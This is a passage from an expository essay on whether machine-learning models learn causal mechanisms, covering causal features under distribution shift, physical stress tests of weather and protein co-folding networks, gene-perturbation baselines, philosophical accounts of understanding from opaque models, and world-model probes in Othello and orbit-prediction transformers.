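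The slides for the 2026 conference version, *When Shifts Happen*, include a partial replication using Nastl and Hardt's three groups of features. In new environments, an ordinary neural network was right 69.7% of the time with causal features, 73.8% with arguably causal features and 73.3% with all features. The causal features gave the lowest accuracy with all five training methods. But the arguably causal features narrowly beat the full set with three of the methods, so the advantage of using all features is less consistent than the 2024 results suggest.

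### Which changes favour causal features

How well a model predicts in new conditions depends on what has changed, as an invented skin clinic shows. Among its patients with high sun exposure, 20% have skin cancer. A mark appears on 90% of those with cancer and 10% of those without. A model that uses only exposure, a cause, predicts a 20% chance of cancer for all these patients. A model that also uses the mark, a symptom, predicts 69% for patients who have it and 3% for those who don't. The table gives each model's average squared error for patients with high exposure at a new clinic.

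| What is different at the new clinic | Cause only | Cause and symptom |
|---|---|---|
| More of its patients have high sun exposure | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| The mark appears on half of all patients, ill or not | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Cancer is twice as common at the same exposure | 0.28 | 0.10 |

If the cause becomes more or less common, both models remain correct, and the one that includes the symptom is more precise. If the way the symptom arises changes, the causal model does better, because the symptom is now misleading. If an unrecorded cause makes the cancer itself more common, both models underestimate the risk, but the symptom still separates most of the ill from the healthy.

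The symptom also has to change a good deal before it is better to ignore it. Machlanski and colleagues simulated an outcome of the form

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise,

where x is a causal feature, r stands for the non-causal ones, and s is 1 in training. With s still at 1, the model with all features won, and with s at −1 the causal model won. The crossover is easy to find with a single r. Let a and b equal 1, and let x, r and the noise be independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The model with both features then has an average squared error of (s − 1)² + 1, and the causal model has s² + 1. These are equal at s = 1/2, so the non-causal relation must lose more than half its strength before the causal model wins.

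*CAFE* (2026) provides evidence that causal knowledge helps predictions hold up in new conditions. CAFE is a system that uses an approximate causal graph to guide, but not strictly limit, the new features it constructs. In tests that disturbed the inputs but left the causal mechanisms intact, its performance fell three to four times less than that of the best correlation-based tools. The theory requires intact mechanisms, which nobody could guarantee in a further test on US census data. In that test, CAFE kept 91.4% to 95.2% of its original performance when moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018.

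People seldom know in advance which relations will change, and they cannot learn this from the old environments' data alone. A few labelled examples from the new environment can help. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust et al., 2026) analyses how many a linear model needs. If the best candidate set of features beats each of the others by at least Δ in average squared error, the number of examples needed to exploit this advantage grows in proportion to 1/Δ, and no method can reliably do so with substantially fewer. Large shifts tend to make Δ large, so causal knowledge is most useful when conditions change a lot. When they change little, choosing between the candidates may take enough examples to train a good model from scratch.

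## Scientific prediction by networks that state no mechanism

Taking a model to another hospital or state tests it on whatever happens to be different there. If theory or a laboratory experiment gives the right answer, scientists can also change one thing on purpose and see whether the prediction changes as it should. Researchers have tried this with networks that state no law or mechanism but forecast the weather, predict how molecules bind to proteins, or predict what happens in a cell when someone switches a gene on or off.

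### Disturbing a learned atmosphere

Conventional weather models solve equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. Pangu-Weather, a neural network, has no such equations. It takes in the temperature, humidity, wind and pressure across the globe at one moment and predicts their values some hours later. Forecasters feed each prediction back in to look further ahead. Its developers trained it on data for 1979 to 2017 from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather.

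Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, asked whether Pangu-Weather had learned how air moves or only which weather pattern usually comes next. In the real atmosphere, a local disturbance takes time to reach distant places. They expected a disturbance in Pangu-Weather to affect the whole globe at once, because nothing in the training prevented this.

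They started from the average atmosphere for a season, which is smoother than the weather on any actual day and so unlike the training data. Let x̄ be this average state and N(x̄) the network's prediction one step later. The two differ, so Hakim and Masanam subtracted the difference at every step:

x(t+1) = N(x(t)) − (N(x̄) − x̄) + a

If x(t) equals x̄ and a is zero, x(t+1) is also x̄, so the atmosphere stays the same until someone disturbs it. They can do this by changing the starting state or by using a to disturb every step.

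One experiment lowered a pressure surface several kilometres above the North Pacific by 100 metres in one region and added no wind. Air should flow towards the low, and the Earth's rotation should turn it to the right until it circles the low instead of filling it. The network predicted that after an hour air would be moving inwards at about 5 metres per second. After three hours, the predicted speed was about 10 metres per second and the wind had turned clockwise. After six hours, the wind blew nearly parallel to the contours, and the dip had shrunk from 100 metres to 58. The timing is about right for that latitude. In a repeat on the equator, where the rotation has much less effect, the wind turned more slowly.

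Another experiment placed a patch of low pressure in the tropical Atlantic. It grew into a hurricane only if its pressure started more than about 5 hectopascals below average. Hurricanes get their energy from condensing water vapour, and when Hakim and Masanam removed all the water vapour, a previously fast-growing storm died away. A slight, steady warming of the tropics produced waves that spread over several weeks and were stronger in the winter hemisphere, as theory predicts. A disturbance near the start of the Pacific storm track set off a realistic series of storms in winter and much weaker ones in summer.

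The agreement is qualitative. Hakim and Masanam chose the experiments themselves and did not run a physics-based model on the same disturbances, so we don't know how large the network's errors were. But the results contradicted their expectation in every experiment, which is good evidence that the network had learned more than a collection of typical weather maps.

Removing the water vapour is an intervention, and the network had learned only from observations. It could still get the answer right because the current state of the atmosphere includes most of what determines the state a few hours later, so hidden common causes have little influence. When a network's inputs include all the causes, what usually follows a state is also what would follow if somebody created that state, at least for states similar to those in the records. This can fail when a cause is missing from the inputs. Pangu-Weather's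 inputs do not include sea temperature, for example. Warm air over the ocean is partly a sign of warm water, so the network may overestimate the effect of warming the air alone.

### Storms stronger than any in training

Networks of this kind now forecast the weather up to ten days ahead better than the best conventional models on many measures, and run at least ten thousand times faster. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examines how such a network handles a storm stronger than any in its training data. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the records.

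They could not wait for one, so they created the gap themselves by removing strong storms from the training data. They trained FourCastNet, a network similar to Pangu-Weather, 25 times, using five versions of the ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015 and five sets of random starting weights for each. Then they tested the networks on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose central pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5, the strongest class. (The lower the pressure, the stronger the storm.)

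| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Everything | Fairly accurate, but somewhat too weak |
| A quarter removed at random, keeping all strong tropical storms | About the same |
| A quarter removed, including every moment with a tropical storm below 988 hPa (roughly Category 3 to 5) | Storms barely pass 980 hPa, or weaken |
| Strong storms removed in one ocean only | In that ocean, storms intensify, many to well below 970 hPa, but less accurately than with all the data |

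Hurricane Lee in 2023 illustrates the third row. Its winds rose by 140 kilometres an hour in one day. Almost all the forecasts from networks trained on strong storms eventually predicted a pressure below 970 hPa, but about a day late. Every forecast from the networks trained without strong storms predicted a pressure above 980 hPa for all five days, which would have led the public to expect a much milder storm. When Sun and colleagues started a forecast with a storm already stronger than any in the reduced data, these networks predicted that it would weaken.

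The usual scores did not show this, because the networks trained without strong storms did as well as the others on everyday global weather, weaker storms and storm paths.

The networks' training data still included low pressures, because winter storms outside the tropics often go below 988 hPa. But those storms get their energy differently, and their low pressures occur with different winds. Training on tropical storms from another ocean helped much more. For 3 of the 13 test storms in the Western Pacific, the networks trained without strong storms from that region did about as well as those trained on all the data. So the networks can generalize from strong tropical storms in one ocean to those in another, but not from weaker tropical storms to stronger ones.

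Sun and colleagues also checked a physical law. Above the layer of air near the surface, the winds of a tropical cyclone approximately obey

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

where Z is the height of a pressure surface, r the distance from the centre, V the wind speed, g the acceleration due to gravity and f a number that depends on latitude. At 20 degrees north, for example, a wind of 50 metres per second 50 kilometres from the centre requires the pressure surface to rise by about 5.4 metres for every kilometre outwards. The strong storms in ERA5 obey the law. The forecast storms broke it within about 200 kilometres of the centre, and those from the successful networks obeyed it no better than those from the unsuccessful ones. A network can therefore forecast a storm's pressure well without getting the relation between pressure and wind right. This also suggests that adding the law to the training would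 not be enough to make a network forecast unseen storms.

Sun and colleagues connect their question to whether AI can "actually learn and understand". Someone who knows how a cyclone draws energy from the sea can work out that a stronger one is possible without having seen it. By that standard, FourCastNet understood little about cyclones. It is one of the older networks and takes less computing to train, which is why they could train it 25 times. Sun and colleagues expect newer networks to fail in the same way because those networks learn in the same way, but they say this still needs testing. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) offers some later support, citing a study that found physics-based models better than AI at forecasting record-breaking extremes.

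In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made a weather model produce an extreme storm on purpose. They used the method developers use to train networks, but adjusted the starting weather instead of the weights. Small changes made the simulated Hurricane Fiona, which went north over the Atlantic in 2022, turn west into the United States as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. Such storms could be useful for emergency planning, but there is no real storm to compare them with, and a search for extreme results may also find cases where the model is wrong.

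### Binding sites that no longer bind

Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein, a chain of amino acids folded into a particular shape. AlphaFold 3 and similar networks take the protein's amino acid sequence and the small molecule, or ligand, and predict the structure of the two together. In one standard test, AlphaFold 3 placed about 81% of ligands within 2 ångströms of their true position, a distance comparable to the width of an atom. The best earlier method placed 38% that accurately.

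Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested whether these networks' predictions reflect the forces that hold a ligand in place. They started with CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. They changed the 11 amino acids that touch ATP and generated new predictions with four networks (AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1). They also ran a physical simulation to estimate how likely ATP was to stay bound.

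| Change to the 11 amino acids | Simulated probability that ATP stays bound | What the networks predicted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | ATP in the pocket |
| All replaced by glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of the contacts | 0.42 | ATP in much the same position |
| All replaced by phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the pocket | 0.00 | ATP still in the pocket or drawn towards it, sometimes with overlapping atoms |
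| Each replaced by one of very different size and polarity | 0.00 | ATP still in the pocket |

The glycine result is weaker evidence against the networks than it looks, because ATP would often stay where it was, according to the simulation. The networks are plainly wrong in the last two rows.

CDK2 was in the training data, so the networks might have memorized it. MEK1 was not, and three of the four networks still put the ligand in nearly the same place after every change. The fourth had misplaced it even in the original protein. Masters and colleagues then tested AlphaFold 3 alone on 285 proteins, making the same three kinds of change. Among its high-confidence predictions, 78% were correct for the original proteins, and between 42% and 52% still had the ligand in its original position after the changes. Some of these later placements may be correct, since they report simulations for only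 two proteins.

Changing the ligand gave more mixed results. Glucose binds to one enzyme through hydrogen bonds, and each added methyl group removes one of the groups that form them. In the simulation, the probability of binding fell from 0.91 to 0.81 with one methyl group and to 0.06 with two. AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom gradually moved the sugar out of the binding site as methyl groups were added. Boltz-1 left it close to the original site even with all five methyl groups. Chai-1 moved it out after the first, which Masters and colleagues count in its favour, although this seems too early judging by their own simulation.

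A plausible explanation for the failures is that the networks rely on a protein's resemblance to its relatives. Most of these networks also receive the sequences and structures of related proteins, which a program looks up in a database. Changing a few amino acids may not alter the search results, and then most of the input stays the same. Related proteins usually have similar pockets and bind similar molecules, so family resemblance predicts binding very well unless someone has destroyed the pocket. It is a shortcut in the same sense as the metal token on an X-ray.

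This may be why the weather network did better. Humidity varies from day to day, so the records include storms in drier air. But working enzymes with blocked pockets rarely evolve, and the structures that biologists collect mostly show ligands that do bind.

A network can still be useful in drug discovery without the right physics. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* recounts that structures from the earlier AlphaFold 2 appeared worse than experimental ones in tests on known ligands, but when researchers searched for new ligands, they found about as many, and equally good ones, with either. These researchers worked with natural proteins, however. A protein engineer who redesigns a pocket, as Masters and colleagues did, has much less reason to trust the prediction.

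### Gene perturbations and simple baselines

Geneticists can turn a gene's activity up or down in living cells and measure how every other gene's activity changes. They can't test every combination, because 20,000 genes form about 200 million pairs, so several groups have trained networks to predict the results. Some are "foundation models", trained first on data from millions of cells that haven't been altered this way and then on a smaller number of experiments in which cells have.

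Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five foundation models and two other networks with some very simple rules. They used data from an experiment that raised the activity of 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. The networks learned from all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other half.

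One of the simple rules adds the two separate effects on a logarithmic scale. If gene A alone doubles the activity of a third gene and gene B alone quadruples it, the rule predicts that A and B together will raise it eightfold. All seven networks had substantially larger errors than this rule, even though it uses no data on pairs.

Adding separate effects can't predict interactions, in which a pair of genes has an effect that the separate effects wouldn't suggest. Interactions are the main reason to want a more complicated model. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions out of a possible 124,000. None of the networks was better at finding them than a rule that always predicts no change from an untreated cell. For most genes, three of the networks predicted the same activity whichever pair the biologists had activated.

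They also tested predictions for genes not perturbed in the training data. No network consistently beat a simple linear model, or even the average result of the training experiments. The linear model consistently beat everything else when it was given information from perturbation experiments on a different type of cell, but information from the foundation models' pretraining on ordinary cells added little.

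Pearl's distinction between seeing and doing would lead us to expect this, since the helpful data came from interventions and the unhelpful data mostly from observation. But another possible explanation is that all the test data came from cancer cell lines, and the developers of at least one foundation model had deliberately left such cells out of its pretraining.

Earlier studies reached more optimistic conclusions partly because they compared the networks with weaker baselines. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, the 2023 paper that introduced one of the seven networks, compared that network with a rule of no change, a simulated gene network and an older neural network that was not meant to handle unseen genes, but not with the average of the training experiments. Another 2025 paper, *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and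 reveal foundation model effectiveness*, by Wong, Hill and Moccia of the drug company Pfizer, also found that a simple baseline beat the best deep learning methods.

Defenders of the networks question the way researchers score them. Suppose, for example, that a perturbation changes 10 genes out of 1,000 by 2 units each. Predicting no change gives a total squared error of 10 × 2² = 40. A network that predicts those 10 genes exactly but is off by 0.3 on each of the other 990 has an error of 990 × 0.3² ≈ 89. Predicting no change scores better, although a biologist could use only the network to find out which genes will respond.

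A prediction can also score well without containing anything specific to the perturbed gene. If most perturbations stress cells in the same way, the average of all perturbed cells will be close to the truth every time. *Systema* (2025) proposes a way to evaluate how well predictions capture effects beyond these shared ones. Across ten datasets, its simple averages did about as well as three established methods.

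Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tried several other scores for the pairs, including the error on only the genes that changed most, and the overall result stayed the same. But newer studies have found measures on which foundation models do better, and *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review from 2026, concludes that "the jury is still out". It recommends choosing the measure to suit the intended use. In July 2026, *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reported that a simpler method matched or beat deep networks on four datasets, although the task was to predict how a new group of cells would respond to a stimulus already tested on other groups. So far, the evidence gives little reason to think that these networks have learned how genes regulate one another.

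### What scientists learn from a model they cannot follow

Even if a network passed every such test, its users might not understand its predictions. Pangu-Weather can forecast a hurricane, but no forecaster can follow the calculation through its millions of weights.

Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that scientists can gain understanding from a model without knowing how it computes its results. Scientists often use calculations whose details they don't know. For example, a climate scientist whose model computes a factorial need not know which of several methods the computer uses. In Sullivan's view, understanding depends on how much evidence connects the model to what it represents. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty".

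Her first example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which is so simple that he ran it with coins on a checkerboard. A coin of either kind moves if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. The board ends up segregated, although every coin would stay in an evenly mixed neighbourhood. This shows how segregation *could* arise without racist institutions. The model was easy to understand, but it didn't explain why any actual city was segregated until years later, when sociologists collected evidence that the kind of preference it models influences where people move.

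Sullivan then compares three networks that are equally hard to follow:

- One identifies melanoma, a skin cancer, from photographs. Doctors already know a lot about how the appearance of a mole relates to cancer, so the link is strong, and the network can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy.
- Deep Patient predicts many diseases from medical records. It did badly on diabetes without complications, perhaps because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups. This suggests that it relies partly on doctors' decisions to order tests, and the link is weaker.
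- The last guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites, with an AUC of 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women when it has five pictures of each person. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth. But the pictures also differ in grooming and in the conventions of dating profiles, so Sullivan thinks the network provides no understanding of where sexual orientation comes from.

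Since the three are equally opaque but differ in how much understanding they give, Sullivan concludes that the link makes the difference.

The comparison shows that the link matters, but it can't show that opacity doesn't matter, because opacity is the same in all three cases. Similarly, two students with equally poor eyesight may get different marks, but glasses might still help them both.

Critics also reject the analogy with the factorial. We know exactly what a factorial is, whatever method the computer uses, but nobody has a comparable description of what a network computes. Even black-and-white images of handwritten digits, at 28 by 28 pixels, allow about 10²³⁶ possible inputs, and the standard test uses only 10,000 images. Sullivan anticipates this objection and argues that methods such as saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect the output, tell us enough.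 But a saliency map describes only one image at a time, and some popular saliency methods fail basic checks of whether the map depends on what the network has learned.

The critics' best point is that opacity and link uncertainty are hard to separate. The researchers who gave up their pneumonia networks in the 1990s were uncertain about the link because they couldn't see inside the networks. I think the critics are right about most networks in use, but the tests on weather and proteins show that looking inside is not the only way to reduce that uncertainty. Masters and colleagues changed the input to the protein networks, read the output, and found that the networks ignore a blocked pocket. However, such tests reveal only the errors that somebody thinks to look for.

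Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, asks what it would take for a scientist who has predicted a thunderstorm with a network to understand why it will happen. Drawing on several accounts of understanding, he requires an explanation that is at least roughly correct, and a scientist who accepts it for good reasons and can reason with it. The network's prediction does amount to an argument:

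1. The atmosphere is now in state x.
2. The atmosphere behaves in such a way that the network's function f correctly gives its later state.
3. So the later state will be f(x).

The second premise names no law, cause or mechanism. In a conventional simulation, the equations of fluid motion take its place, and they also explain how water flows in a pipe. Perhaps somebody could break f down into such laws, in which case the network would contain an explanation. But its users usually don't know whether it does, so they can't accept the explanation or reason with it. Beisbart mentions researchers who recovered the law of gravity from a network trained on planetary orbits, but they had already built much of Newton's mechanics into it.

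A scientist can also run the network again with a different input to find out what would have happened otherwise. Beisbart doubts that this is enough, because the ability then belongs to the person and the computer together. That seems too strict if the runs lead to something the person can state. After Hakim and Masanam's experiment, a forecaster could say that a hurricane needs moist air to form, and could use this without the network. Beisbart allows for such cases, since he accepts that scientists can extract explanatory information from a network through careful investigation. He denies only that a successful prediction provides it automatically.

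One of his examples is a study by Knüsel and Baumberger, who used a simpler machine learning model trained on the Earth's temperature and the factors that warm or cool it. The model reproduced the observed warming when the human contribution was included and showed no warming when it was left out. For this result to support the conclusion that people are causing the warming, the model must represent the climate accurately. Any other quantity that rose steadily over the same period might have passed the same test. Scientists rule out such alternatives using physics, which the model does not contain.

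In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2026) argues from cases like this that Sullivan has misidentified what users of networks lack. Schelling invented his rule and needed evidence that it applied to real cities, whereas a network is already derived from data about its subject. Its users instead lack knowledge of the causal mechanism behind the pattern, a gap Jensen calls "mechanism uncertainty". The asthma rule fits this description well, because the pattern was real and only the reason for it, intensive care, was missing. Jensen therefore compares networks to phenomenological models, which describe how quantities vary together without explaining why.

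Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2025), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, make a similar comparison and argue that building a network depends little on the theories of the science that uses it. This helps explain why the same methods work on both storms and cells, and why the results include no mechanism in either case.

A network might understand its subject without passing that understanding on. Freeborn thinks that networks often have some understanding, but that it is "symbolically misaligned" with the target, so a network's internal terms don't correspond neatly to the things scientists talk about. Somebody would have to translate that understanding before scientists could share it. Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, argue that neuroscientists who use networks face no fundamental trade-off between prediction and understanding, even though the networks are hard to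 understand.

Hakim and Masanam suggest that scientists try out many ideas on Pangu-Weather, because it is fast and easy to set up, and then test the few promising ones in a physics-based model. This would work well for ordinary storms. For the most extreme ones, Sun and colleagues' results suggest that the network's predictions could lead a scientist to discard a correct idea before testing it in the physics-based model.

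## Whether sequence prediction yields a model of the world

When Hakim and Masanam removed the water vapour from Pangu-Weather's atmosphere and the storm died away, the network behaved as if it contained a model of how storms grow. They tested only its outputs, but other researchers have looked inside networks trained on much simpler sequences, such as the moves of a board game or the positions of a planet. These researchers know exactly what produced the sequences, so they can check whether a network has a world model. A world model is an internal representation of a system's states and how they change, in a form that the network can use for more than one task.

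### How prediction could produce a model

Suppose a counter starts on the leftmost of five squares in a row. At each step it randomly moves one square left, moves one square right or stays, but it can't move left from the first square or right from the fifth. A network is given the moves so far and has to predict which moves are possible next. To do this, it has to compute the counter's position, which is one plus the number of right moves minus the number of left moves.

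No network could memorise all of the more than 10⁴³ possible lists of 100 moves, but counting works for every list. If training favours simple solutions, the network may come to compute the counter's position even though nobody told it about the squares. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) develops a theory in which this depends on how strongly training favours low complexity, on the training tasks and on the network's architecture.

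The training task doesn't require a complete model, however. The same moves are possible from squares two, three and four. The network has to count to determine whether the counter has reached an end, but the training doesn't reward it for distinguishing the three middle squares in its final answer or for making the position available for other tasks.

### Reading and editing activations

Correct predictions alone don't show that a network has a model, because they could come from a lookup table like Block's. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) therefore proposes criteria for what the network must contain. The criteria cover only the current state of the world, not the effects of actions, so they are weaker than the definition above.

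Researchers usually start by trying to predict the state from the network's activations, which are the numbers its units output while it processes an input. They train a second, very simple model, called a probe, to make this prediction. If the probe is accurate on new examples, the activations contain information about the state.

But the information may have been easy to read from the input before the network processed it. You can tell which way a pendulum is swinging from two successive positions, though not from one. The mathematician Floris Takens proved more broadly that if a system's state consists of n numbers, 2n + 1 successive readings of one quantity are generally enough to reconstruct it. So a researcher who finds a planet's velocity in a network's activations may have found only what the last two inputs already contained. Li and colleagues therefore call a world model "learned"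 only if an equally simple probe can't read it from the input, and "emergent" only if such a probe can't read it from the output either.

A network may also contain a state without using it. Researchers test for this by editing the activations and checking whether the output changes accordingly. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found one unit that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. By fixing this unit's value, they could make the network write either positive or negative text.

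Such an edit intervenes on the network, not on the world. Imagine a network that forecasts rain from a photograph of a barometer and has a unit that tracks the needle's position. Editing that unit will change the forecast, which shows that the network uses the needle's position to make the forecast. It doesn't show that the needle causes rain, or that the network represents what does. Editing experiments can establish the causal structure of the network's computation, but not whether it matches the causal structure of the world.

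### The Othello experiments

The best-known experiments of this kind use Othello, a game on an eight-by-eight board. A player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A move is legal only if it traps at least one disc, so the network needs information about the state of the board to predict legal moves.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. It received only the names of the squares where players had placed discs, never the rules or the board. In new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. When they removed all games with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so the network had not just memorised games.

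A two-layer probe could identify the contents of a square from the network's activations with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. Li and colleagues then edited the activations so that the probe's output changed for one disc. After the edit, the network's predictions of legal moves on the changed board contained an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. This worked even for boards that can't occur in a legal game.

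Simpler, linear probes had failed. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white. A linear probe trained to detect whose disc it was proved right up to 99.6% of the time, and they could change a disc in the network's representation of the board by adding a vector. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the test to seven language models and concluded that all of them had learned the board's layout.

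So a network trained only on prediction can form a representation of a hidden state and use it. But Othello is a favourable case because the moves completely determine the board. Hidden common causes therefore matter even less here than they did for Pangu-Weather.

### Ten million solar systems

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits, as Kepler could, also learns the force law that Newton used to explain them. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets and a star of half to five times the sun's mass. The planets obeyed Newton's laws but did not affect one another. Each sequence listed the positions of all the planets at intervals of either a week or six months.

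They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a token. Then they trained a network with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens.

The network predicted the orbits of new solar systems very well, with an R² (the share of the variation that the predictions account for) above 0.9999. This slightly overstates the network's skill, because planets don't move far in a week and repeating the last position would also score well. But the network's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than this simple rule's one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

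### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues tested what the network had learned beyond prediction by giving it new tasks with very few examples. Many rules fit a few examples, so the way a learner extrapolates from them reveals its inductive bias. If the network has learned a world model, it should extrapolate using rules that depend on the state of that world. The researchers call this test an inductive bias probe, although unlike the probes above it doesn't examine activations.

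The test is easiest to follow for the counter on five squares, which they also used. The lists "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end on square two. Vafa and colleagues labelled each square 0 or 1 at random, fine-tuned the network on 100 lists with these labels, and recorded its predictions for other lists. They repeated this with 100 random sets of labels and calculated two scores:

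- The score for treating equal states alike is high if two lists that end on the same square get the same prediction.
- The score for telling different states apart is high if lists that end on different squares often get different predictions.

Both measures are necessary, because a network that always predicts 1 would score perfectly on the first and fail the second. On both, a score of 1 is perfect and a score of 0 is no better than an uninformative model's. In Othello, two move sequences have the same state if they lead to the same board.

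| | Treats equal states alike | Tells different states apart |
|---|---|---|
| Counter, transformer (the design behind most language models) | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Counter, LSTM (an older design that reads one item at a time) | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Othello, transformer | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Othello, transformer with no earlier training on games | 0.71 | 0.84 |

All the trained networks in the table predicted legal moves at least 99.9% of the time. But training the transformer on 20 million Othello games did not improve either score.

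This need not contradict the editing experiments, because a network can use the board to choose moves without relying on it when it learns something else. When each board gets a random label, 100 examples give little evidence that the label depends on the board rather than on the order of the moves. The test therefore shows which of the two the network relies on when the examples fit both, which is more demanding than testing whether it represents the board at all. Training on games had clearly taught the transformer something about the board. On a more natural task, deciding which colour had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a transformer that started from scratch.

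Vafa and colleagues also found that the Othello transformer was worse at telling two boards apart when they allowed the same moves, scoring 0.46 compared with 0.63 when the moves differed. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often got discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. We should expect both results from a training task that, like the counter's, rewards only knowledge of the possible moves.

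For the orbits, the state consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Because these quantities are continuous, Vafa and colleagues used random linear functions of the state as labels. They then compared the network's extrapolations with those of an "oracle" that received the true state. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

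### Five laws of gravity

They then tested for Newton's law directly. The force between a planet and its star is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on 1% of the true force vectors for the eight planets of our own solar system, and its predictions for the remaining points were poor.

Next, they fine-tuned it to predict the size of the force in thousands of other solar systems. They took five samples of its predictions and applied symbolic regression to each, which searches for a short formula that fits. It returned five different formulas, including

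F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

The first equation doesn't include distance, and its right-hand side always lies between 0.54 and 1. Under Newton's law, the force on a planet is 19,600 times stronger when its distance from its star is 0.3 times the Earth's distance from the sun than when it is 42 times the Earth's distance.

The result shows that the predictions follow no simple law, and certainly not Newton's. It doesn't show that the network calculates cosines of cosines, because symbolic regression always returns some formula, and if the predictions are mostly wrong, the formula mostly describes their errors.

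The oracle in this experiment based each prediction on the two labelled cases whose true states were most similar to the new one. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from its predictions all five times, so there were enough examples for a learner that knew the state. But the oracle had an unfair advantage over the network because it was given the masses. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier star, so the network could not have inferred that mass from the positions.

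Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this problem by including two labelled points from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions reveal both masses. The formula for that network was F ∝ m₁ / eʳ, which is still wrong, so missing information about the masses can't be the whole explanation.

The researchers gave a similar task to three language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 times and the size of the force at 10 of them, and had to give the size of the force at the other 440. Most of the results were poor, even though these models could certainly have stated Newton's law. But the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, and the models are now more than a year old.

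### What the orbit network was missing

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the network failed. They made three changes to how a transformer learns orbits, none of which gave it information about ellipses or gravity.

**Continuous positions.** The 7,000 bins start out as unrelated random vectors, so the vectors for two neighbouring bins are initially no more alike than those for two bins at opposite ends of the solar system. Liu and colleagues found that a linear probe of the network released by Vafa and colleagues could recover a bin's position only roughly, with an R² of 0.86. A circular orbit looked like four fuzzy clouds. Such imprecise positions make it difficult to calculate a force that depends on distance.

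In experiments on simple waves, the map improved with more data and with fewer bins. Doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data for a map of the same quality, according to their fitted formula. They therefore dropped the bins and gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

The second change was to add a moderate amount of **random noise** to the past positions during training. Vafa and colleagues had also tried continuous coordinates, but found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues traced this to accumulating errors. When a network uses its own predictions as inputs, small mistakes grow until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. The noise trained the network to recover from such mistakes. With this change, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every dataset size.

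These two changes produced good predictions but not Newton's law. The third change was a **short memory**. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's position r follows approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − (Δt)² GM r(t) / |r(t)|³

where M is the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the sun's pull. Only the two latest positions appear in the equation, so Liu and colleagues restricted the network to those two. Then they used linear probes to look for the force, and for the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse.

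| Past positions available | R² for the ellipse | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

The network with the long memory had apparently learned to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it, as Kepler would have done. The network with the short memory had to rely on something like Newton's gravitational force.

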